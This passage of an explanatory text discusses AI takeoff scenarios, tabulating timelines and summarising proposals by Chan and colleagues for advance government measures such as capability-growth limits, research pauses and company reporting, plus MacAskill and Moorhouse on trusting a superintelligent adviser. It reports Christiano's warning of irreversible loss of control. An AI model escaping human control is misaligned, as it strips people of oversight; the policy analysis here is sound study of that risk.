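| Both | Perhaps one to three years after AI takes over AI research |
| Superintelligence without a Singularity | Years or decades of steadily more capable systems |
| A Singularity without superintelligence | Years while AI replaces workers, then very little |
| Neither | Decades, with different industries changing at different times |

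If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does now, it would make twenty years' worth of progress in the two years it might take to pass a law. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears. They suggest limits on how fast capabilities may rise, ways to pause particular research in data centres, and emergency plans. They also warn that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favoured.

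MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how many of the resulting problems people could leave for a superintelligent adviser to solve. Waiting for the adviser works only if it is available and people can trust it before the problem becomes urgent. Some opportunities to act close even earlier.

A gradual takeoff would give more warning, but the danger could still be near if the takeoff began years ago. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano, after years of expecting a relatively gradual takeoff, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

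A government should also watch for different signs in each case. In Christiano's slow takeoff, faster economic growth would come before superintelligence and could serve as a warning. In a software explosion, the first signs would appear inside a few companies, so Chan and colleagues want those companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide spending between people and computing. If a government waited for faster growth instead, it might act only after a superintelligence existed.
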